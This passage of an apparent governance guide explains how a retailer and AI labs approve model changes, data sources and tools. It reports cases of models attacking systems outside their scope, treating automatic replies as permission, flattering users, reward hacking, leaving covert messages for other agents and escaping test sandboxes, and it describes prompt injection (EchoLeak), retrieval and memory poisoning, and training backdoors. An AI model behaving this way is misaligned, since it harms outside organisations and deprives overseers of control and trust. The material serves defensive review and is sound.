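Software can check thousands of outputs for a forbidden link or an excessive refund, but a person often has to judge tone or accuracy. Reading 3,000 drafts at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, so the retailer can automate the attack tests and have staff read a smaller sample of ordinary replies.

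These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but running 60 attacks five times each gives less information than running 300 different attacks. If *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between repeats of the same attack, the effective number of attempts is roughly *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as about 100 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

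Testers should also decide in advance when to stop. If they check the results every day and stop when the new model looks good, the stated error rates no longer apply. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Why adaptive attackers weaken these figures

A test set stays fixed, while an attacker can study each failed attempt and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* defeated most of the defences it tested by adapting its attacks in this way.

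The 1 per cent bound applies only to attacks similar to the 300 that the retailer tried. Bazinska and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attacks matters. The attacks in their public dataset scored 0.18 on average, while the best 210, which they withheld, averaged 0.56. They had selected those 210 for their high scores, so a gap was inevitable, but a company that tested a new model only with the public set would still overestimate the model's security.

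The 63 per cent figure is based on every attempt having the same 1 per cent chance of success. If an attacker learns enough from the first 50 attempts to raise the chance to 5 per cent for the next 50, the probability of at least one success is about 95 per cent. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked.

Adaptation also weakens the comparison of 3 and 5 per cent. Most of the retailer's attacks come from attempts to fool the old model, so the new one may score better only because nobody has looked for its particular weaknesses. Bazinska and colleagues found no strong bias of this kind, as the seven models their players attacked scored about the same on average as the others. But they kept attacks that worked well across all seven, whereas the retailer's list comes from attacks on a single model.

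The retailer should therefore also give a skilled tester two days to attack the new model, with permission to change tactics after each failure. This won't produce a reliable success rate, but it may reveal an attack that isn't on the fixed list. The wrapper's spending limits matter even more, because they hold no matter how often attacks succeed.

### Acting outside the instructions

A model can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which models under test at AISI acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI then built simulations to measure this kind of behaviour safely.

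Souly and colleagues used such simulations to compare GPT-6 Astra with two older OpenAI models. Each model received a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a defined target. In the main scenarios, the model started with a summary of failed earlier attempts, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. The researchers recorded whether the model kept to the target or attacked outsiders.

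Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The researchers believe nothing in the prompts encouraged it to do so.

The test conditions limit what a buyer can conclude from these rates. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios. They used 90 to measure the general pattern and separately studied the ten that had most often provoked the behaviour in Astra. They ran each scenario five times but tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

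The main uncertainty is whether the models realised that the environment was simulated. Astra often questioned whether parts of it were real, and sometimes gave that doubt as a reason to proceed. This may explain some of the increase over Sol, but the researchers can't tell how much. They still count the behaviour as a failure to follow instructions, because the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real.

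OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This and AISI's result could both be right, because AISI deliberately looked for situations in which a model was stuck and had a forbidden way out, which may be rare in routine coding work. An average over ordinary support tickets could hide the same problem at the retailer.

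In the ten scenarios that provoked Astra most, adding a sentence that put everything unlisted out of scope reduced completed attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A clear instruction is therefore well worth adding when the retailer sets up its own trials, but the retailer can't rely on it alone.

Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of those runs, and always received the same automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that message as permission in 44 per cent of the runs. The older models never asked, so an automatic "please continue" could have seemed harmless until the upgrade. The retailer should check what its software sends when the model asks a question. Any request for more authority should go to a person or be refused.

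The retailer runs its trials on tickets where the usual process fails. In one, a customer demands more money after reaching the £20 limit. In another, the payment service keeps returning an error. The testers count every attempt the model makes to get around the rules, including those the wrapper blocks, because an attempt shows how the model might behave under weaker limits.

### Warning signs before the GPT-4o release

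A team can collect the right evidence at an approval gate and still approve a bad change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' comments but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

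The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The live comparison also relied on what users liked, so a model that flattered them could do well in it.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user comparisons over the testers' impressions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the figures look good. It also plans to offer some updates to volunteers first. The retailer can record each objection from a tester and require a named person either to test it or to explain in writing why the release should go ahead. Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would be impractical, since someone will nearly always object.

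A sycophantic model would be expensive for the retailer. Customers might rate the assistant more highly if it accepted every complaint and offered a refund. If an employee who reads the new drafts says that they "give in too easily", the reviewers could select 100 old tickets in which the returns policy required a refusal and count how many refunds each version refuses.

OpenAI also admits that its release notes lacked enough information about the changes, and that it didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle. A customer who relied on those notes to identify changes would have had little warning.

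### Shadow running, limited release and rollback

The reviewers can't anticipate every problem before release, so the retailer introduces the new model in stages.

In shadow running, the new model receives a copy of each live ticket while the old model continues to handle it. The new model's drafts and proposed refunds go into a log. Nobody sends the drafts, and the refund wrapper stays in test mode so that customers don't receive two payments. This lets the retailer compare the versions on current tickets, including kinds missing from the test set. Shadow running can't show how customers would respond to the new replies, or what would happen after the actions the new model proposed.

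In a limited release, the new model handles a small share of real work. Suppose the retailer receives 600 tickets a day and gives 5 per cent of them to the new model. A fault that affects 1 per cent of tickets has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing among the first day's 30, so a first day without a visible fault is weak evidence that the model has none. Over ten days and 300 tickets, the chance of the fault appearing rises to 95 per cent. The retailer should choose the tickets at random, because staff might otherwise send the new model only easy ones.

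Rollback, or returning to the previous version, can take time even when a company controls both versions. OpenAI completed the release of a GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The retailer should rehearse its rollback before the limited release. The rollback has to restore the old prompt, settings and filters along with the old model, because a prompt that suits one version may not suit the other. It can't recover refunds or messages that have already gone out.

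### When the supplier sets the deadline

The retailer can return to the old model only while the supplier still runs it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. After the shutdown date, customers' software can no longer use the model through OpenAI's standard API.

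Pinned models can be shut down fairly soon after release. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, 16 months later. In the same thread, a customer asks whether the undated name of a smaller GPT-5 model will keep working and which version it will point to. Switching to the undated name might prevent an outage, but the version would no longer be pinned.

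Reviewers should check the date for the exact service they use. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it available through the API, so an announcement about one product may not apply to another.

With six months' notice, the retailer could schedule its upgrade like this:

| Weeks after notice | Work | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | List the affected approvals, set every option and update the attack tests | The supplier can't explain an important change |
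| 5–8 | Compare both versions, run the boundary trials and have a tester attack the new one | An attack gets past the wrapper, results are clearly worse, or nobody has resolved an objection |
| 9–10 | Run the new model in shadow | It proposes many more refunds, or larger ones, without a good reason |
| 11–14 | Give it 5 per cent of tickets, with an employee confirming every refund | Staff find a serious error, or the rollback rehearsal fails |
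| 15–18 | Move all tickets to it and continue confirming refunds | Corrections rise above the agreed level |
| 19–26 | Keep the old model ready in case of late problems | The supplier brings the retirement date forward |

The schedule leaves eight weeks in which the new model does all the work and the old one is still available. If the retailer waited until the last day to switch, it would have no rollback. Refund confirmation continues past week 18 if the new model has not completed its 500 supervised payments by then.

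A retirement date also puts pressure on the reviewers, because refusing the new model won't keep the old one running. They can still decide what the new model is allowed to do. If it writes good drafts but fails the boundary trials, they can approve it for drafts only and have staff handle refunds again. If the drafts are poor too, the retailer can test another supplier's model or have staff write replies for a while.

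If the retailer ran a downloadable model on its own machines, it would no longer depend on a supplier's retirement dates, but it would have to maintain the machines and provide its own filters. Bazinska and colleagues found that closed models were generally more secure than downloadable ones, although part of the gap may come from the protections that suppliers add around closed models. Moving to a downloadable model is also a model change, so the retailer would need to complete the same tests before the old model shuts down.

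## Approving a new data source

The product team's request to add the reviews feed has been pending since the retailer approved the refund tool. It now goes to joint review, and the reviewers can't rely on the old one-page threat model because it was written for an assistant without tools.

They first establish how the reviews would reach the model, because that determines how long a bad review can do harm and whether anyone can remove it.

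### Retrieval, memory and training

In retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant text when a question arrives and adds it to the model's input. It usually converts the question and every stored text into vectors, then picks the few texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. With memory, the software saves notes from one session and supplies them in later ones. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

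An attacker can poison any of the three, but the defences differ. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) therefore consider the word "poisoning" too vague unless the writer also states where the bad data enters.

| Route | How long a bad item lasts | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Until someone deletes it from the source and from every copy | Log which passages went into each answer, and search the stored texts for similar ones | Delete the item, its vector and any saved answers that used it |
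| Memory | Until someone deletes the note, even if the original text has gone | Record which session and which text produced each note | Delete the note and anything later notes took from it |
| Training | As long as the model is in use, though more training may weaken its effect | Search the training set, and test the model, which may behave normally most of the time | Return to a version trained before the item arrived, or retrain without it |

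Memory is the easiest of these routes to overlook, because the assistant can write a bad note without anyone requesting a change. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that hostile text from outside can make an assistant save a false memory about its user, which influences later sessions after the text is gone. The attack worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Prompt-based defences gave inconsistent protection.

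Ordinary companies already try to manipulate AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, telling the visitor's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count doesn't show how many assistants obeyed.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) ran 155 multi-session test cases on five memory systems. All five were susceptible, but the effects varied so much between systems that results from one are a poor guide to another. *MemSecBench* (2026) tracked 310 cases to see whether a bad memory lasted, whether it led to a harmful result, and whether the agent could then be repaired selectively. Every combination of agent software and model it tested was open to attack.

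*MemPoison* (2026) found that checking notes as the assistant writes them is much less effective once an attacker goes beyond directly corrupting a memory, for example by planting one that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The retailer can avoid the problem for now by keeping reviews out of the assistant's memory.

### Questions for the gate

1. **Who can write to the source, now and later?** The requester should name everyone who can add or edit text, including people who do so indirectly. A supplier's product manual may look closed until somebody notices that it includes a page of customers' tips. "Later" matters because the source's owner can let in new writers without touching the assistant. The product team might import reviews from another shop next spring, so it has to agree to file a change request first.

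2. **Do the source's access rules still hold once the model can quote it?** A personnel folder may be closed to most employees, but if the assistant's own account can read it, anyone who can question the assistant may learn what it contains. As Natanzi and Tang point out, retrieval can show users documents they should not see even when the model itself is safe. The software should check the permissions of the person who will receive the answer, and do so before it retrieves anything. A good test uses two accounts, only one of which may open the folder, and asks the assistant from each for a distinctive sentence in it. Fine-tuning offers no equivalent check, because everyone who uses the model gets the same weights.

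3. **Where did the data come from, and may the organisation use it this way?** Provenance is the record of where data originated and who has changed it since. Permission is a separate matter. Customers wrote their reviews for a product page, and the terms they accepted might allow the retailer to summarise them but not to train a model on them. Somebody who understands the licence and the privacy notice should answer in writing for each route, since permission to retrieve a text doesn't settle whether the retailer may store it as a memory or train on it.

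4. **What could a hostile passage cause, given the tools present?** The reviewer should assume that the model obeys the passage and work out the worst result. The approval should list the tools that this answer assumes.

5. **Can someone trace and withdraw a single item?** The best evidence is a rehearsal. An engineer adds a harmless marked review, finds every draft that used it, deletes it and checks again the next day. The last step catches a common fault, in which the nightly import brings the deleted item back.

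### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an outsider could steal confidential data through Copilot by sending an employee one e-mail.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how the attack worked in *EchoLeak*. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot would retrieve the e-mail along with internal material, follow the e-mail's instructions, and put sensitive information into its answer in a form that the employee's software sent out automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before public disclosure, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

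Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a commercial AI system, although only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, saw it as another case of the lethal trifecta rather than something new.

Copilot could access only what the employee was entitled to read, so a reviewer who checked only permissions would have found nothing wrong. The problem came from combining internal files written by colleagues with an inbox that anyone with the employee's address could write to. A reviewer who assessed the inbox and the files on separate forms, a month apart, might have approved both.

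The attack got past all of Microsoft's defences, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on links and images in answers. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text apart from internal documents in the model's input, and basing access on where a text came from. They accept that this makes an assistant less useful, since it may ignore something relevant in a customer's e-mail.

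### Approving text that nobody has read

The reviewers of the refund tool could inspect its code and pin its version. They can't do that with customer reviews, because most of the ones the assistant will read haven't been written yet. If customers post 80 a day, the feed will deliver about 29,000 in its first year, and reading every review on the site today wouldn't tell the product team what those will contain.

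An attacker can also wait until the source is approved. A sample taken beforehand mostly shows what honest customers write when nobody has a reason to attack the assistant, so approval has to depend on conditions that still apply after the feed goes live.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets as legitimate channels that an attacker can use to submit hostile text. The attacker need not be the chatbot's user, so a filter that inspects only the user's message will miss text submitted this way.

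Some sources don't have to be open channels. The returns policy changes a few times a year, so the retailer can store an approved copy, record its hash and check each new edition. It could also take customer reviews in weekly batches. The delay would give moderators time to remove obvious fakes, but nobody will read 560 reviews a week looking for attacks.

### What CISA and its partners advise

On 22 May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance issued jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance, *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. It covers three kinds of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is change over time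 in the data a working system receives.

Its advice on provenance and integrity follows an item from arrival onwards:

- Before taking in a dataset, the organisation checks it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material and doesn't store anything suspicious. It signs the dataset digitally on arrival.
- A signed, append-only record keeps each later change as a new entry, and whoever makes the change signs it. This helps investigators find where a bad item came from.
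- The organisation verifies and validates again each time new data or user feedback enters the model.
- The system's output generally gets the same classification as its input, so a summary of confidential records is confidential too.
- Buyers of datasets and models should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free of known compromised data.

The guidance also covers how data can change after approval. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the owner of a listed site may let its domain name expire. Anyone who then buys the name can replace the content. Buying control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. To defend against this, the curator publishes a hash of each item, and users discard any item that no longer matches its hash. NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for this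 sort of checking not to use web-crawled data.

Hashes and signatures would have helped against a swapped web page. They do much less against a hostile review, because it is already hostile when it arrives and its hash will still match. Similarly, according to the guidance, signed metadata on images and other media gives context about their origin but can't establish that the content is true.

NSA's test for telling drift from an attack is only a rough guide. It suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. Fifty fake reviews about melting kettles would stand out if they were all posted in one night, but at two a week for six months they would look like reports of a real fault.

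### How much a planted passage can do

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early measurement of this risk. The attacker picked a question and a wrong answer, then added texts designed to make the system give that answer. The attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time with five such texts per question in a database of millions.

The test favored the attacker. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that the software retrieved only five texts, so the attacker's texts could take all five places. Such a test shows whether a model repeats what it reads when it has no other texts to draw on. A more realistic test puts one bad text among several good ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still manipulated the answers, partly by describing the correct answer as out of date.

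Korn tried that attack on four system designs, using the same model and 921 factual questions in each. The attack succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time in the simplest design, which gives the model ten retrieved passages and asks for an answer. It succeeded 24.4 per cent of the time in a design that lets the model use a small program to work through all the material on a topic. Without an attack, both designs answered about 92 per cent of questions correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the difference in vulnerability. A change to how the software gathers and combines passages should therefore have a change record, even if the sources and the model stay the same.

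The amount of correct text in a data source also affects how well poisoning attacks work. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences, then repeated the attacks on databases with more correct material added. The success rate of one version of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on the same set of questions. The strongest single-text attack fell less, from 88 to 50 per cent.

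An attacker first has to get a malicious text retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) searched 11 standard collections with natural questions and found that malicious text never came up unless someone had optimised it for retrieval, though the paper also shows that this barrier can be overcome. The barrier hardly exists at the retailer, because its software would select reviews by product number and an attacker would only have to review the right kettle. If the software took the three newest reviews, it would include a malicious one posted recently, even if the kettle had four hundred older, honest reviews.

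These rates come largely from encyclopedia-style questions with one correct answer. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that a collection's subject affects its security, so the retailer would have to run its own tests to find the rate for kettle reviews.

### Checking the source or checking each item

| | Checks on the source | Checks on each item |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Who can write, how the operator screens them, who owns the source and on what terms | The text itself: links, hidden characters, wording that resembles an instruction |
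| When they run | At approval, and when the writers, owner or terms change | Whenever an item arrives or the software retrieves it |
| What they catch | Sources that are open, abandoned or badly run | Attacks that resemble known ones |
| What they miss | A hostile item from a permitted writer | New wording, and false claims that read like honest ones |
| Main cost | A few hours of somebody's time per source | Computing, and good items lost to false alarms |

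*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes an item check. The software scores each web page before the model sees it, based on the page's relevance, signs of search manipulation and the likelihood that it contains instructions, and quarantines pages that score above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to quarantine at most 0.5 per cent of clean pages in a calibration set. At the retailer, that rate would quarantine about 150 honest reviews a year, which is a small loss. The evidence that the software works covers only families of attack that the developers used while building it.

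Checks on individual items can also fail when an attacker plants more of them. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector on a system that retrieves five passages at a time. When one passage was poisoned, the detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. When all five were poisoned, it caught none. A system that retrieves product reviews would face much the same problem if a new kettle's only reviews were three fakes.

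A defence can also create errors. In one test, an automatic search for the attacker's claim found that TrustRAG appeared to remove it from 20 of 100 answers and introduce it into 20 others. When the researchers read all 40 answers, they found that 16 of the removals were real but only six of the introductions were. The other 14 answers mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it. Someone relying on the search alone would have concluded that the defence was useless.

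Instructing the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the rate at which it endorsed the attacker's answer from 35 to 61 per cent, according to an AI judge. The main model in these tests was a small one from 2024, and a current model might respond better to such a warning. The result is still a good reason to measure a warning's effect before counting it as a control.

The retailer needs both kinds of check. Source checks take little effort and establish whether a feed should be connected at all. Item checks then reduce the number of bad passages. Zhang and colleagues found that detection did little against most of their attacks and that combining defences helped only partly, so limiting what the model can do while reading matters more than either check.

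### Poisoned documents in a training set

The retailer has also considered fine-tuning a model on its hundreds of thousands of old tickets, a few of which could be bad. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a small share of bad data makes a difference. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

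The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce nonsense only when the trigger phrase was present.

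The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. With Llama, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

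These experiments weaken one piece of the May 2025 guidance. When there are few poisoned examples, NSA suggests adding clean training data to outnumber them. Mixing in more clean data barely helped in the experiments. Continuing to train on clean text after the poisoning did weaken a backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

The figure of 250 documents is not a general threshold. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a more complex one might need more documents. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

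The fine-tuning experiments also apply less directly to old tickets, because the attacker in them wrote both the request and the reply. A customer writes only the ticket, and an employee writes the reply that the model learns to imitate, so a customer should find it harder to plant a behaviour. It would be easier if the retailer trained on replies that the assistant had drafted and nobody had corrected.

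Removing a backdoor is the bigger difficulty. It may not show up in ordinary tests, because the tests won't contain the trigger. If the retailer finds a bad ticket, it can't delete the ticket's effect from the weights. It should keep a copy of the exact training set and the model from before the fine-tuning, so it can restore the old model or retrain. Retrieval is the better choice for text that strangers can write, unless there is a strong reason to train on it.

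### The reviews feed at the gate

The product team has asked for the assistant to read up to three reviews alongside each ticket and order record. The old threat model already covered fake links and false claims in drafts. With the refund tool, an assistant that obeyed a hostile review could also pay £20 on every eligible ticket about a kettle until it reached the daily limit of £500. The money would go to real customers, so a thief would gain little, but a competitor might plant such a review to hurt the business.

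They could refuse the feed, but the product team has a fair point that customers like to know when a fault is common. They ask instead for a design in which a separate process reads each product's reviews overnight and writes a short summary. The process has no tools or memory and can't read tickets or order records. The summary appears as plain text on the employee's screen beside the draft, under the label "From public reviews, not checked".

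The summary never enters the assistant's input. If it did, a hostile review could influence a refund. When an employee selects a fault from a fixed list, ordinary software adds to the reply a standard sentence saying that other buyers have reported that fault.

| Question | What the reviewers found | Condition of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Anyone who buys a product | Confirmed buyers only; importing reviews from elsewhere needs a new request |
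| Do access rules hold? | The reviews are public but the order records are not | The summary process can read published reviews and nothing else |
| May the retailer use them this way? | The site's terms allow summaries and don't mention training | No training on reviews, and no saving them in memory |
| What could a hostile passage cause? | A false or insulting summary on an employee's screen | No tools, no links or images in summaries, and none of their text in the assistant's input |
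| Can someone withdraw an item? | Each summary lists the reviews it used | Support can remove a review and its summary within an hour, and the import can't restore it |

Before release, an engineer adds 100 hostile reviews to a test copy of the site, each with a unique code word, and searches the assistant's input log for those words. There should be no matches. The engineer also times how long it takes to withdraw one marked review. Support staff then compare 50 summaries with the reviews behind them, since a summary can be wrong even without an attack.

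Fifty false reviews could still persuade an employee that the kettles melt. The standard sentence is therefore available only for faults that the product team has confirmed, and a sudden run of similar reviews alerts that team. This makes the feature slower than the product team wanted, because a new fault may take several days to confirm.

Someone will probably suggest later that the assistant read the summaries itself, to save employees a few seconds per ticket. That request has to come back to joint review because, although the summaries will look like the retailer's own writing by then, their contents will still come from strangers.

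## Changes inside AI laboratories

The retailer's supplier changes a model many times before customers see a new version name. It trains the model, tests it, lets employees use it and decides whether to release it. In 2026, failures during testing allowed models from OpenAI and Anthropic to break into other organisations' computers.

### What counts as a change

A developer of advanced models runs thousands of experiments, and nearly all of them differ slightly from the last. Five kinds of difference deserve a change record because they can invalidate an assumption behind an earlier approval.

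| Change | Assumption it can break | Question for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | The new model will behave like the one already tested | Could any task in this run reward cheating? |
| A changed test environment | The model can't reach anything outside the test | Who has tried to get out of this version, and when? |
| Network access for a test | The model will affect only the named targets | What else can it reach, including through shared services? |
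| Safeguards switched off for measurement | Another layer will stop a dangerous action | Which layers remain, and do they work on their own? |
| Wider internal use of an unreleased model | Earlier tests covered what employees will ask of it | How long will it run, and did any test last that long? |

Developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off when they test a model before release, because a filter that blocks hacking requests also hides how well the model can hack. But the model may behave very differently without its safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside a cyber test could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. Approval of the finished product is therefore poor evidence of how the same model will behave in a test.

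Wider internal use can also reveal problems that tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. A limited group of employees used it and ran into failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused their access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

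### OpenAI's restart on 7 July

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in isolated environments with their cyber safeguards off. They had no direct internet connection and fetched software packages from an internal service, using a credential that many of them shared. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tests.

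Three assumptions had proved false. The package service was supposed to supply only packages, but it also gave the agents a way to reach the internet. OpenAI had meant each run to be separate, but agents in different runs left messages for each other on the service. OpenAI had also expected agents to solve the tasks as set. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

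Staff had several chances to notice:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent taking part in the messaging and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the package service failed, responders discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and spent two days on repairs.
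- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

The restart was the clearest example of a decision about a change. OpenAI had repaired the faults that it knew of, but the rebuilt service was a new test environment and might contain others. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know at the time that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered.

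The claim that a gate question on 7 July would have prevented the break-in relies on hindsight. An engineer asked whether the environment was isolated could honestly have answered yes. Requiring an attempted escape might or might not have exposed the second flaw. The case for stopping on 27 June relies less on hindsight, because responders already knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, though it too says this in hindsight.

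OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it learned what to look for.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

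Afterwards, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment, required stronger isolation and restricted network access. It is also writing rules on who may pause work after a misalignment incident and who approves a restart. A rule on when to stop would have helped the on-call staff in June.

### Anthropic's open test environment

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were taking cyber tests in another organisation's environment, with their safeguards switched off. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

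The false statement may itself have caused harm. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models had accepted that everything was simulated, and may then have explained away evidence to the contrary. The models were also reckless in pursuing a narrow goal.

The outside evaluator could have checked the connection before each run, and Anthropic could have asked for proof. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its security drive that spring. It also generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

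A gate question looks more useful here than in OpenAI's case, because testing for an open connection is routine and doesn't require discovering an unknown flaw. This judgment still relies partly on hindsight, since an evaluator might have tested one machine and then run the model on another. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

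Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet connection.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment.
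- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its scope.

The rule on wording takes little effort to follow, and it is sensible because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so checking the configuration wouldn't have prevented the separate incident there. Such a test depends on monitors that can detect when the model goes beyond its targets. Anthropic also found that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

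### Training tasks that change the model

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Each task comes with an environment, meaning the tools the model may use and the program that scores its work. If the model can earn the reward by cheating, which developers call reward hacking, training strengthens the cheating. An edit to an environment can therefore change how the finished model behaves, even when nobody intended it to.

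OpenAI found signs of this when it looked back at the research model's training. Over one run, the model probed its surroundings more and more often, and sometimes earned a reward for it.

Anthropic tested the connection directly by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. The environments were deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm two or three flawed ones would do among thousands.

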